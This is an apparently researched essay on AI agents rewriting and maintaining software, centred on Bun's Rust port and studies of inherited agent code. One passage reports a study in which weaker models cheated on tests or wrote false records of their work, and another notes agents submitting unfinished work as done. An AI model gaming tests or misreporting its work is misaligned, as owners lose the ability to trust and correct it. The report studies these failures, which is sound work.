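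The file-name limit went wrong in another way. The Zig code calculated the size of each storage block, but an agent put in the number 64 instead. A comment beside it correctly explained that the number was a stand-in until a later phase of the work, yet it was never replaced. The lower limit then exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig. Rust stopped the program when this happened, whereas the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the list without any warning.

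Sumner compares the 19 regressions with 128 bugs in the last Zig version that were fixed in the new one. The comparison favours the rewrite, but he made it six weeks before the stable release, when fewer people had tried the code. Rust's guarantees also don't cover all of the code, because programmers can mark a block `unsafe`, which lets it do things that the compiler can't check. In July, about 13,000 such markings covered roughly 4% of some 780,000 lines. Most of the blocks were single lines, such as a call to a C library, and Sumner expects the number to fall. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, takes the number as a sign that the rewrite did not deliver the safety that justified it. That seems too harsh, since the other 96% gets checks that no part of the Zig code had. But the count doesn't show how many unsafe blocks contain a mistake, and the team has since put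 the code through eleven rounds of security review, also by Claude.

### What carried over

The program's behaviour survived the change of language, so far as the tests covered it. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and use Bun from the outside, so they ran unchanged on the new version. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, considers this crucial because it let the agents check their own work against a fixed standard. A project whose tests call its internal functions directly would have had to translate the tests too, and might have introduced errors in doing so.

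The other was the architecture. Sumner wanted Rust that looked as if a machine had converted it line by line, even where a Rust programmer would have written it differently, so that his team could still navigate the code. He thinks anyone who understood the Zig code understands the Rust.

The port kept some of the old reasons along with the structure. Sumner shows a function before and after the port, and both versions contain a comment that describes a quirk of TypeScript and then gives a reason for it, starting with "Presumably this is because". The same comment appears in esbuild, the program from which Sumner ported the first piece of Bun in 2021. One programmer's guess about another team's motives has therefore been copied through two translations, still worded as a guess.

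The outside analysis of the change history found that, at the merge, the team left about 710,000 lines of Zig in the repository for reference, although the code was no longer part of the program. It also found that the team had removed internal porting notes the day before. The notes remain in the version history, but a maintainer has to know they existed to look for them.

### The case for regenerating code

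Chad Fowler, a software engineer who argued in 2013 for replacing servers instead of repairing them, now makes a similar case for code, under the name "regenerative software". He argues that if a model can produce a component in an hour, nobody needs to maintain the old one. A team should treat the code as disposable and put its care into what outlasts any version, mainly the specification of what the component must do and the tests that check it. On this view, the reason for a thirty-second wait in an old payment program hardly matters, because the wait belongs in the specification if it is a requirement, and otherwise the next version can do without it.

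Replacing code instead of maintaining it can be liberating, and Bun partly supports this. The rewrite reversed a choice of language that Sumner had regarded as practically irreversible. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who rejects the complaint that such rewrites are easy because the old program supplies the answers. Dix thinks that a good enough verification system will let AI refine very complex software until it works.

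Fowler recommends throwing away the old code and asking for a new program that passes the tests, but the Bun team had its agents translate the old code. They worked from 535,496 lines of Zig, which Sumner insisted they follow closely. That code was by far the most detailed specification anyone had, and it settled thousands of questions that no test covered. Gergely adds that the method needs an engineer who knows the codebase very well, and here that was the man who had written the first version by himself. Translation now takes much less work when the original code and its author are both available. Nobody has tested whether a model could regenerate Bun from its tests and documents without the old code or its author.

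### Behaviour that nobody promised

The usual reply to Fowler starts from Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a program has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever the documentation promises. A replacement then has to preserve more than the specification describes.

*Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), the notes for the August release, lists many changes that users may have to adapt to. Most correct Bun's behaviour to match Node.js or a published standard and do not result from the translation, but they show how much users had built on incorrect behaviour. When a program tried to read a file from a certain position, Bun used to start at an earlier one. Some users had evidently added their own correction, because the team tells them in the notes to remove it. Once Bun fixed the original mistake, their correction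 became a bug. Elsewhere the team kept a misspelled property name, `checksumAlgorithme`, working alongside the correct spelling.

エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log of moving two projects to Bun 1.4, lists four things that broke. One was a configuration file that Bun had always accepted, although its contents were ambiguous under the rules of the TOML format. Bun 1.4 has a stricter TOML reader, which passes all 708 cases in the format's official test suite. It rejected the file, and a project that had worked no longer started. In another case, a call that used to return all the waiting data returned only the first piece. Each repair was small, but the projects had few tests, so the developer had to find the problems by starting the programs and sending them requests.

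Oren Eini, who created the database RavenDB, makes the objection with the example of returning to a program after six months. Suppose the program issues invoices, and its owner wants to add a field. A model regenerates the program from the specification with the new field, and it passes every test. But the new version lists items by price, while the old one listed them in the order of purchase. The specification didn't set an order, so the new program meets it, but a customer's accounting system relied on the old order to match lines by position. A maintainer editing the old code would probably have left the order unchanged.

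A defender of regeneration can fairly answer that the tests should have covered the order, but a team can only write tests for dependencies it knows about, and customers rarely report theirs. A better answer is to compare the two versions directly. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the team did this for a later port, of a tool that checks TypeScript programs for errors. The port passes all 51,210 official conformance checks, but the team thought this wasn't enough, so it deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects and compared the errors that the new tool and the original reported. Each one had to match in file, line, column and error code.

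This catches unwritten dependencies only for the inputs the team tries, and only while the old program still runs. So even a team that plans to regenerate everything has a reason to keep its old versions.

### Whether cheap rewriting stops software from rotting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that large systems rot as people adapt them. He discusses this in software in *The Age of Em* (2016), and sees something similar in firms and legal codes. A new system suits its original surroundings. As these change, people adjust it piece by piece, and each adjustment relies on earlier ones, until almost any change disturbs something else. Eventually it's easier to start afresh than to adapt the old system again. But by then other systems may have grown around it, so replacing it means changing them too.

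Cheap rewriting should help by making a fresh start affordable, but how much it helps depends on what the rewrite keeps. Piirainen reports that Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, has called Bun's old code "Hacks on top of hacks". Zig had just lost Bun, one of its best-known users, which may have sharpened his criticism. If he is right, a port that follows the original line by line reproduces the hacks in Rust. The rewrite removed one source of decay, the hand-written memory clean-up, but deliberately kept the accumulated structure. Sumner plans to refactor the code gradually, which is ordinary maintenance.

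A team that redesigns a system from scratch removes more of its accumulated flaws, but also loses more of the behaviour users rely on. Making code cheaper to write doesn't remove that trade-off, because most of the work caused by a changed behaviour falls on the users, who each have to find out what broke.

Bun's relation to Node.js is a good example of entrenchment. Node.js dates from 2009, and so much software depends on it that Bun has to imitate it. Bun 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node's own tests than the previous version did, and many of the listed changes make small details match Node's, even the capital letters in a certificate's serial number. The agents' speed made Bun follow Node's decisions more exactly. Hanson's argument therefore holds up fairly well for interfaces, the points where one program meets another. Inside a program, where the owner can change everything at once, easy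 rewriting does seem to weaken the argument, as long as someone is willing to redesign the code rather than just translate it.

### What the people still understand

Sumner could judge the translation because he knew the original. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and read much of the code himself with the two languages side by side. So in May, his team probably understood Bun almost as well as they had before the move.

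It is less clear how long that lasts. Piirainen reports that in the month before the August release, an automated account called robobun made 15,800 commits to the project and Sumner made 790. No one can read robobun's roughly five hundred commits a day, though not all of them end up in the product. The project also had more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting. Sumner said that six months earlier most proposals had come from people prompting Claude, and that most now came from "Claude prompting Claude". The Rust code resembled the Zig on the day of the merge, but each later change weakens the resemblance a little.

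Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, calls this loss *cognitive debt*. Unlike technical debt, which consists of shortcuts in the code that make later work harder, cognitive debt builds up in people when a system changes faster than their understanding of it. Storey describes a student team in one of her courses that, by the seventh or eighth week of building a product, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when she talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. The program fit Naur's account of a dead program, even though the whole team was still together.

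One anecdote proves little, but there is some experimental evidence on the mechanism. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a randomized trial, done at Anthropic, with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used Python regularly, and none knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at the same time. Each had to write two small features with Trio. Half could use an AI chat assistant, which could write the full solution if asked, and half worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had done.

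The group with AI scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference in understanding. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. Those who left the coding or the debugging to it averaged below 40%, while those who asked for explanations, or asked conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. But people chose how to use it, so perhaps the more curious engineers asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Some of the groups also had only two to four members.

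The study measured one short task and a quiz taken straight afterwards. Its participants were learning something new, whereas Sumner supervised the translation of a program he already knew, and its assistant only answered questions in a chat window. The study still raises a worry about long-lived code. Sumner learned Bun by writing it, but an engineer who joins the team in 2028 will work on a program that agents wrote and maintain, and may never get the experience that made Sumner a competent supervisor. There are now also measurements of whether later agents can maintain such a codebase by themselves.

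### Dependence and the means of correction

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has to take some account of what they want. As AI does more of the work, the government depends less on its citizens and has less reason to consider their wishes. This can happen without any AI seizing power. Each replacement of people by AI looks sensible at the time, and those who hold back lose out to competitors. After enough replacements, people may no longer have the skills or leverage to change course.

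Applied to software, the argument is about the owner's ability to correct the code. If neither the owner nor their staff can read it, they correct it by asking an agent. The owner then has no independent way to notice if the agent makes a mistake it can't detect, or puts its supplier's interests ahead of the owner's.

Bun also illustrates the main objection. Sumner had spent years fixing the same sorts of bugs in a language he had no practical way to leave, until AI made it possible. More generally, people who have capable and honest AI systems can ask them what is going wrong and have them fix it, so depending on such systems could give people more control over their affairs. The argument of Kulveit et al. seems to require AI that is capable enough to take over everything, yet fails to warn anyone about the result.

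The objection is strong, but it depends on the word "honest" and on owners being able to tell when an answer is wrong. Owners can also lose access to a model. Gergely reports that US export controls made Fable unavailable for a while in mid-2026, only weeks after it had finished rewriting Bun. The team still had a test suite that runs without any AI and a founder who could read the code.

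## Inherited agent code: who maintains it and how well

An agent that takes over an existing program usually lacks the knowledge that Sumner had of Bun, and has only what an earlier agent or programmer left in the repository. To measure the effect, researchers have compared how often agents succeed at the same task when they build on code that people wrote and when they build on code that an agent wrote.

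### The same task on two foundations

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built this comparison from four benchmarks, which are collections of real software tasks with tests to judge the answers. For each task:

1. The researchers deleted the bodies of the functions the task concerned and left only their names and inputs.
2. An agent wrote new bodies from a description of what the functions should do.
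3. The researchers kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the task itself, so that it had not solved the task in advance.
4. The same model then attempted the task twice, starting once from the developers' functions and once from the agent's.

Step 3 ensured that both starting points worked, as far as the tests could show. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model built on agent code instead of human code.

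| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | FeatBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 |

Agent code was the worse starting point in twelve of the sixteen comparisons. Some of these differences are tiny, though. The FeatBench results cover only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's 12.5-point drop there is a difference of two tasks, and each model attempted each task only once from each starting point. SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence because it involves larger changes to professional codebases. GLM's success rate there fell from 45.2% to 32.0% on agent code, while GPT-5 did about equally well from either starting point. Averaged over the models, the drop was largest for refactoring (8.2 points) and smallest for bug fixes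 (4.1).

To look for a cause, the researchers took the 454 cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. If authorship made no difference, these should have split about evenly, but in 64.3% of them the winner was the attempt on human code. For the 405 cases with complete data, they fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + (terms for model and benchmark)

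Here p is the probability that the attempt on human code was the one that succeeded, and each x is a property of the code or the task. Raising x by one unit multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by e^β, the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the property does not change these odds.

| Property | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's functions have more branches than the human ones | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
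| They have more deeply nested logic | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| They use more operators and operands | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| They have more lines | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| They check inputs or handle errors differently | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| The later change is longer when built on agent code | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Other models solve the task more often | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

The measures in the top four rows are the usual ones for judging whether code will be hard to maintain, but they predicted nothing here. They describe the code's structure. An agent can change how a function handles bad input by altering one line, which barely changes the number of branches or lines but greatly affects the code that calls the function.

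In one C program, for instance, the developers' function returned zero to tell the calling code that an operation had failed, but for certain error messages the agent's function printed the error and continued. Both versions passed the existing tests, but the agent's caused the follow-up task to fail. In a web interface, an agent added a `disabled` property to a menu option, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. The later change copied the property to a new option, and all nine follow-up tests failed.

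Patel and colleagues used another model to find such differences and had a person check 50 of its labels, 48 of which were confirmed. But drift in behaviour explains only part of the gap. They examined 262 cases in which the agent's functions behaved differently and only the attempt on human code succeeded. The difference remained after the second change in 86% of these cases, but the judging model could trace the failed test to it in only 21%. The causes of most of the other failures are unknown.

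The comparison also favours human code because the developers wrote the follow-up tests with their own functions in mind. An agent's version can fail because the agent made a reasonable choice that the developers didn't. In a program with existing users, that is still a fault, since by Hyrum's law somebody will depend on the old behaviour. But the result is weaker evidence about a program like the one at OpenAI, where agents wrote everything and there is no human original.

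### Agents working on their own past changes

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents over longer histories, using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. They turned each change into a task with hidden tests. An agent attempted the second and third tasks both from the code the developers had left after the earlier tasks and from the code the agent itself had left. Each attempt began in a new session, with only the repository carried over.

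The researchers first replayed the developers' own changes and confirmed that tests from earlier tasks still passed, except where a later change had deliberately redefined the behaviour. So if an earlier test failed in the agent's version, the agent was responsible. They ran five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of attempts.

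Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The drop appeared in all ten combinations of system and model, and grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so the later drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

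The gap widened to 14 points when success also required every earlier test to pass. The table uses this stricter measure.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |

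Almost all of the loss comes from the middle row. In about two-thirds of cases, the agent had already failed or broken something before the new task began, and it almost never repaired the damage. The stricter definition explains part of the difference, because it counts old failures that nobody had asked the agent to fix. But those failures also made the new work harder. When they were present, the agent solved the new task, judged on its own, 7.6 points less often.

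One agent was asked to add a function that reads a file comparison from a string. Its code split the string into lines but dropped the line-ending characters, an error the hidden tests caught. On its next task, the same agent found this code, used it as a model and repeated the mistake elsewhere. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' version of the code instead.

Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage where the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. After removing a few tasks that earlier changes had already solved, they could rule out a loss of more than half a point. This seems to contradict Patel and colleagues, who also admitted only code that passed its tests but found that agents usually did worse on it. However, in Patel's experiment the agent had rewritten the functions that the next task concerned, while many of the changes in Pan's were small, with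 a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions. The two experiments also used different models. Neither can show which of these differences matters, so it would be unwise to conclude that agent code is generally safe to build on if it passes its tests.

The agents also never saw the hidden tests from earlier tasks. In an ordinary project, tests stay in the repository, where agents can run them, as Sumner's agents did with Bun's. The two-thirds failure rate should therefore mainly worry owners with few tests. Their easiest remedy is to save the tests from each task and run all of them after every change.

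### How a narrow repair broke a later task

In one of the experiment's histories of parse_crontab, a Python library that reads job schedules, a change passed its own tests but caused trouble two tasks later. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

1. The first task was to make the library's `CronTab` class work with Python 3, which no longer has `xrange`, a Python 2 function for counting through numbers. At the top of the file, the developers defined `xrange` to mean its replacement, `range`. They also listed the accepted number types once, under the name `_number_types`. The agent corrected only the lines that the task exercised, inside a function called `next()`.
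2. Both versions passed the tests for this task and for the next one.
3. Later changes from the project's real history brought in new code that used `xrange` and `_number_types`.
4. The third task was to accept `sun`, for Sunday, as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent succeeded from the developers' code. From its own, neither name existed, so Python stopped with an error, and eight of the ten tests failed in code that had nothing to do with Sundays.

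In Naur's terms, only the developers' edit extended the design. They treated the task as a decision about the whole file, while the agent treated it as a fault in a few lines. No test available at the time could distinguish the two edits. A note such as "all code in this file must run on both versions of Python" would have helped, and OpenAI's decision logs are supposed to record reasons of this kind.

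The case is somewhat artificial, because the people who wrote the code in step 3 were working from the developers' definitions. In a project with only the agent's version, whoever added that code would probably have seen the error on the first run and fixed it quickly. The danger is greater when people work on separate copies and combine them later, or when an agent writes code from its memory of a library's public version.

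Agents sometimes did better starting from their own earlier code than from the developers' code. Among the 619 tasks where the inherited code passed its earlier tests and the new task was still unsolved, agents solved 53 only when they started from their own code and 36 only when they started from the developers'. Their own code tended to help when an earlier change had already touched the functions the next task needed.

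### When a different model takes over

Both experiments used the same model for the earlier and the later change, so they test inheritance but not the switch to a newer model that happens when an owner's usual model retires. Pan and colleagues note that they did not study agents building on another agent's work. A different model might not share the first one's coding habits, which could make the code harder to follow but its mistakes easier to notice.

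*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of inherited work between models from different developers. It gave programming tasks to agents based on DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models, and kept 198 results that the agents had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests. Five other models, including GPT-6-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, then received the original request and the repository or machine as the first agent had left it, but were not told that the earlier attempt had failed. For comparison, each model also tried the same tasks without the earlier work.

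Inheriting work lowered success on DeepSWE, the benchmark that supplied most of the cases, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Yet the inherited work was usually almost right, with the median case passing 98.4% of the hidden tests. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, the second agent submitted its work with exactly the same tests failing as at the start, although it could pass most of those tests when it worked from scratch. One agent read through the inherited changes, ran the project's tests and submitted without editing any files.

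Li and colleagues call this *acceptance bias*, meaning that the agent infers what remains to be done from the existing code instead of going back to the request. The finding somewhat supports Fowler's advice to throw code away, although the agents with a clean start discarded only the failed attempt and still had the rest of the program. It also suggests that an owner should keep the original request with the code and tell a new agent to check the code against it.

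A fuller session record may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, Recovery-Bench, in which agents took over from a weaker agent's failed attempt and could do worse when given more information about that attempt. If a record includes mistaken reasoning, its reader may repeat the mistake.

Stronger models seem to be better at taking over other models' work, but not reliably so. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model takes over a session in which a weaker model has cheated on the tests or written a false record. To pass, the successor had to check and repair the work, tell the team, and make no false claims about it. The results include only tasks that the successor could solve alone.

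Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of these tests, while the much weaker gpt-oss-120b passed 7%. Kimi K3 passed 49% and the later Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 81%. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 64%, compared with 80% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Opus scored much higher for teamwork overall. Li and colleagues similarly found that the ranking of models on DeepSWE reversed when the models had to continue someone else's work. An owner who picks a successor by its score on fresh tasks may therefore pick the wrong one.

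These tests all start from faulty work, and Li and colleagues ask the second agent to finish an old task, not to make a new change. A hospital or bank would want to know whether a 2028 model can extend a working program that a 2026 model wrote, and whether it does this better than the original model could, but none of the four experiments tests this.

### Who does the upkeep in real projects

Studies of public repositories show that people have done most of the maintenance on agent-created code. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 popular projects. Agents made 16.8% of the later commits to the agent-created files, and people made the rest. Agents made 7.0% of the later commits to the human-created files.

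Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked individual lines in 215 repositories and found a similar result. People made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent-written code. When an agent changed such code, it was almost always the same agent that had written it.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, seem to have found the opposite. They looked for later changes that repaired a fault in a merged agent change, and found that the same agent had made 69.6% of these repairs. But they counted only confirmed repairs within 30 days, while the other two studies counted all kinds of maintenance over a longer period.

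| What the study counted | Share made by agents |
|---|---|
| Commits to files that agents had created (Sawada and colleagues) | 17% |
| Commits that changed lines from agents (Rahman and colleagues) | 12% |
| Follow-up changes to code from the agent Devin within 30 days (Rahman and colleagues) | 26% |
| Confirmed repairs of agent changes within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 73% |

The studies are consistent with each other if agents often correct their recent work and then leave the code to people. Devin changed its own code a median of 2.8 days after writing it, and 14 of 20 sampled changes were part of the same piece of work as the original. Copilot returned to its own code after a median of 42 days, mostly for new work.

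Repairs by a different agent were rare, at 3.0%, so these projects offer little evidence about handovers between agents. They offer even less about handovers between models, because "the same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot, and GitHub changes the models inside Copilot. A repair by Copilot six weeks later may have come from a different model, and researchers can't tell from the accounts they use to identify agents.

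The reported share of human work may also be too high, because a change written by an agent counts as human work if a developer commits it under their own name. When Rahman and colleagues also counted agents named as co-authors, the human share fell from 87.7% to 83.7%. The code in all three studies dates from December 2024 to the summer of 2025. The balance has probably shifted toward agents since then, at least in projects like Bun, which has a busy automated account.

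### How the choice of measure reverses the verdict

People who suspect that agent code is disposable often ask how long it survives before somebody changes it. Some researchers have reported that it lasts longer than human code, others that it lasts about as long or less long. Rahman and colleagues analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways to find out how much of this disagreement comes from the method.

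Their main measure is the hazard ratio:

HR = h_agent(t) / h_human(t)

The hazard h(t) is the rate at which people or agents change lines that are still unchanged t days after their merge. The hazard ratio (HR) is the hazard for agent lines divided by the hazard for human lines, so an HR below 1 means that agent lines last longer. Whether Devin's code lasted longer than human code across all the projects depended on what the researchers counted.

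| Way of counting | Hazard ratio for Devin | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts once | 0.90 | Lasts longer |
| Every merged change counts once | 1.19 | Changed sooner |
| Every block of adjacent lines counts once | 1.56 | Changed sooner |
| Every line counts once, but only in changes at least eight months old | 1.70 | Changed sooner |

Much of the swing comes from one very large change to a project called pdfme. It contains 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and hardly anyone has edited them since. The change therefore has a large effect on results counted by line, but it is only one of 412 merged changes, and the eight-month rule excludes it.

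How the uncertainty is estimated matters even more. A commit that deletes a folder of five thousand lines is one decision, but a simple analysis treats it as five thousand independent events. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the 0.90 in the table runs from 0.88 to 0.91. When the researchers allowed for correlation between lines in the same project, the interval widened to 0.43 to 1.89. Of 22 analyses of Devin's code across projects, 15 gave a result of "changed sooner" with the simple method. Only 3 did with the better method, which is about as many as chance would produce.

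A comparison of Devin's code with human code in the same projects showed no difference, but it covered just 31 projects and could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more. The result was steadier for agents that work under closer supervision, whose code tended to last longer than human code. This was mainly because of Copilot, whose lines had a hazard about a third lower than that of human lines in the same projects.

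Averages like these are of little use to the owner of a particular program. In one project, people or agents had changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of the lines written by humans. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%.

### Repairs and technical debt

Survival rates count repairs and improvements alike. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed repair within 30 days, compared with human changes in the same projects, though such repairs were uncommon for both (3.7% and 2.3% of merged changes). But Sawada and colleagues found that bug fixes made up a smaller share of later commits to agent files (11.7%) than to human files (16.8%). After correcting for errors in sorting commits by purpose, Rahman and colleagues found that about a quarter of modifications fixed a defect, for both agent and human code. Agents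 may make more small mistakes that are found quickly, without their code needing more repair in the long run, but there isn't enough evidence here to tell.

Technical debt can build up even if nobody repairs anything. Researchers usually estimate it with static analysis, which inspects code without running it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems identified by such tools were still in the latest version of the code. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a much larger comparison. They will have agents redo fixes that people made before 2021 and track whether debt grows faster from release to release. They have published their design and hypotheses, but no results yet.

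In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, standard measures of code quality did not predict whether an agent could make the next change, so even a clear result would need careful interpretation. The measures may better predict how much text agents have to process. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that a quality score designed around human maintainers is also associated with the amount of text agents process when they review and fix a change. It also cites Storey's distinction between technical debt, cognitive debt and *intent debt*, which is missing written rationale. Static analysis can find a tangled function, but it can't detect that nobody recorded why the function exists.

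### Why an untouched file is hard to interpret

In the first month after creation, agent files in the study by Sawada and colleagues received about half as many commits as human files, and the changes were smaller. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. The commit history doesn't show why agent files changed less. The most obvious explanation is that the code worked and nobody needed to change it, but developers may also have avoided it because they didn't understand it, or the program may hardly have used it.

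Developers may plausibly be avoiding agent-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Seo and colleagues in which developers felt less ownership of code the more independently an agent had produced it. One would also expect long periods without changes in Naur's dead programs.

Suppose an agent wrote the payment program with the thirty-second wait, and its owner now wants faster retries. A team that understood the wait would shorten it, which would add a commit to the file. A team that was afraid to change it might instead put a second program in front to handle urgent payments. The original file would then look stable, and a study of that file would miss the extra work the team did elsewhere because it didn't understand the wait.

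Instead of relying on commit counts, an owner can check logs to see whether the code runs at all and search newer code for workarounds like that second program. The most direct check is to ask a person or an agent to make a small change on a copy of the system and explain why it is safe. If they can't, a lack of recent commits is no reason to assume the code is in good shape.

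## Build-and-Find: recovering an earlier model's design choices

A successor model explaining an old piece of code may be trying to find out what the client wanted, what purpose the code serves, or why the earlier model wrote it that way. In the payment program with the thirty-second wait, the client wanted customers never to pay twice. The wait prevents double payment by outlasting the bank's slowest confirmation. The earlier model may have had neither in mind if it copied the number from another file.

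Only the question about the model's reasons assumes that the model had intentions. The client's wishes belong to people, who may still be there to ask. A part's function is what it contributes to the whole, and an engineer can often find it by removing the part from a copy and watching what fails. Biologists can explain what heart valves do without supposing that anybody designed them. Someone who doubts that models have intentions can replace the question about reasons by asking what in the prompt, the existing code or the training caused the model to write "thirty".

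Most of this is hard to find in code alone, even when people wrote the code. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, searched everything linked to 63 commits in five Java projects. The commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. The need for it and the rejected alternatives were more often in bug reports and discussions before a merge. One commit message in OkHttp, a library for web requests, mentions only dropping support for a protocol extension. A code comment and two bug reports add that, on Android 4.4, a call that set up this extension could crash the program when several tasks used it at once.

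### How the experiment works

*BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) tests *intent recovery*, the ability to work out an artifact's intended behaviour and design choices from the artifact alone. It also partly tests Naur's claim that nobody can revive a program's theory from its text.

1. Lin wrote specifications for two programs, a small database and a small web framework, with 15 questions about each. Every question has four options, and the right one comes from a particular item in the specification.
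2. A builder model received the specification and wrote a complete repository, typically with about 4,200 lines of code.
3. A finder model received a copy of the repository and the questions, but not the specification. It searched the files and chose an answer to each question.
4. A program compared the answers with the specification.

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and two MiMo models from Xiaomi. Each ran at high and low reasoning effort, and all twelve configurations served as both builders and finders. Each builder wrote each program twice, which produced 48 repositories. Of these, 41 compiled, and most of the others failed only because the builder had put the project one folder too deep. Every finder examined every compiling repository three times, for 1,476 runs in total.

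One question is about how the web framework arranges its middleware, the layers of code that each request passes through. In the specified design, all layers share one interface and run in the order the programmer registered them. The wrong options include building the chain at compile time and borrowing it from an existing library. A finder can answer the question by locating the code that registers the layers.

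Accuracy is the share of questions for which the finder picks the specified choice:

accuracy = correct answers / questions scored

The finders scored 96.7% over all questions. Lin also scored them on only the questions where an audit had judged that the repository implemented the specified choice, so that a finder would not lose marks for a builder's omission. On those questions, they scored 98.9%.

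The intentions in this test are Lin's, because the specification fixed the choices before any builder started work. None of the questions is about why a builder made a choice that the specification left open. The results are therefore evidence about the client's wishes and, to some extent, the functions of parts, but not about a model's own reasons.

### How much the finders had to read

With nearly every answer correct, Lin compared the repositories by how much a finder had to read. The measure counts the bytes of new material that a finder retrieves, plus the bytes of its search and read commands. It uses only runs in which the finder answered every scored question correctly. If c(b, f, t) is the average count for finder f on builder b's repositories for task t, then

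R_b = geometric mean, over finders and tasks, of c(b, f, t) / (lowest c of any builder for the same f and t)

A builder whose repositories always needed the least reading would score 1. A score of 1.5 means finders typically read 50% more than they did for the builder whose repositories needed the least.

| Builder | R_b at high reasoning effort | R_b at low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
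| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.87 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 1.64 | 1.93 |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | 1.98 | 1.79 |

Finders therefore read up to about twice as much to reach the same answers, depending on which model had written the code. Lin treats low effort as a sign that a design is easy to find, which is reasonable for present purposes. Lin also observed that the OpenAI models wrote short documentation, while the Claude models wrote longer explanations of the architecture. The measure is less suited to code that has to last, because reading a long explanation adds to the count even if that explanation is the only remaining record of a reason. OpenAI's decision logs would probably make Lopopolo's repository look worse on this scale.

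Finders had almost no advantage on code from their own model family. Lin subtracted the effects of each builder's general clarity and each finder's general skill from the scores. The remainder was positive for OpenAI models reading OpenAI code (+0.076), Claude reading Claude (+0.041) and MiMo reading MiMo (+0.027). Scores were already near 99%, so these figures must be in percentage points, which makes the advantages only hundredths of a point. Claude finders had a slightly larger remainder on MiMo's code (+0.036) than MiMo finders did.

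### Answering without the code

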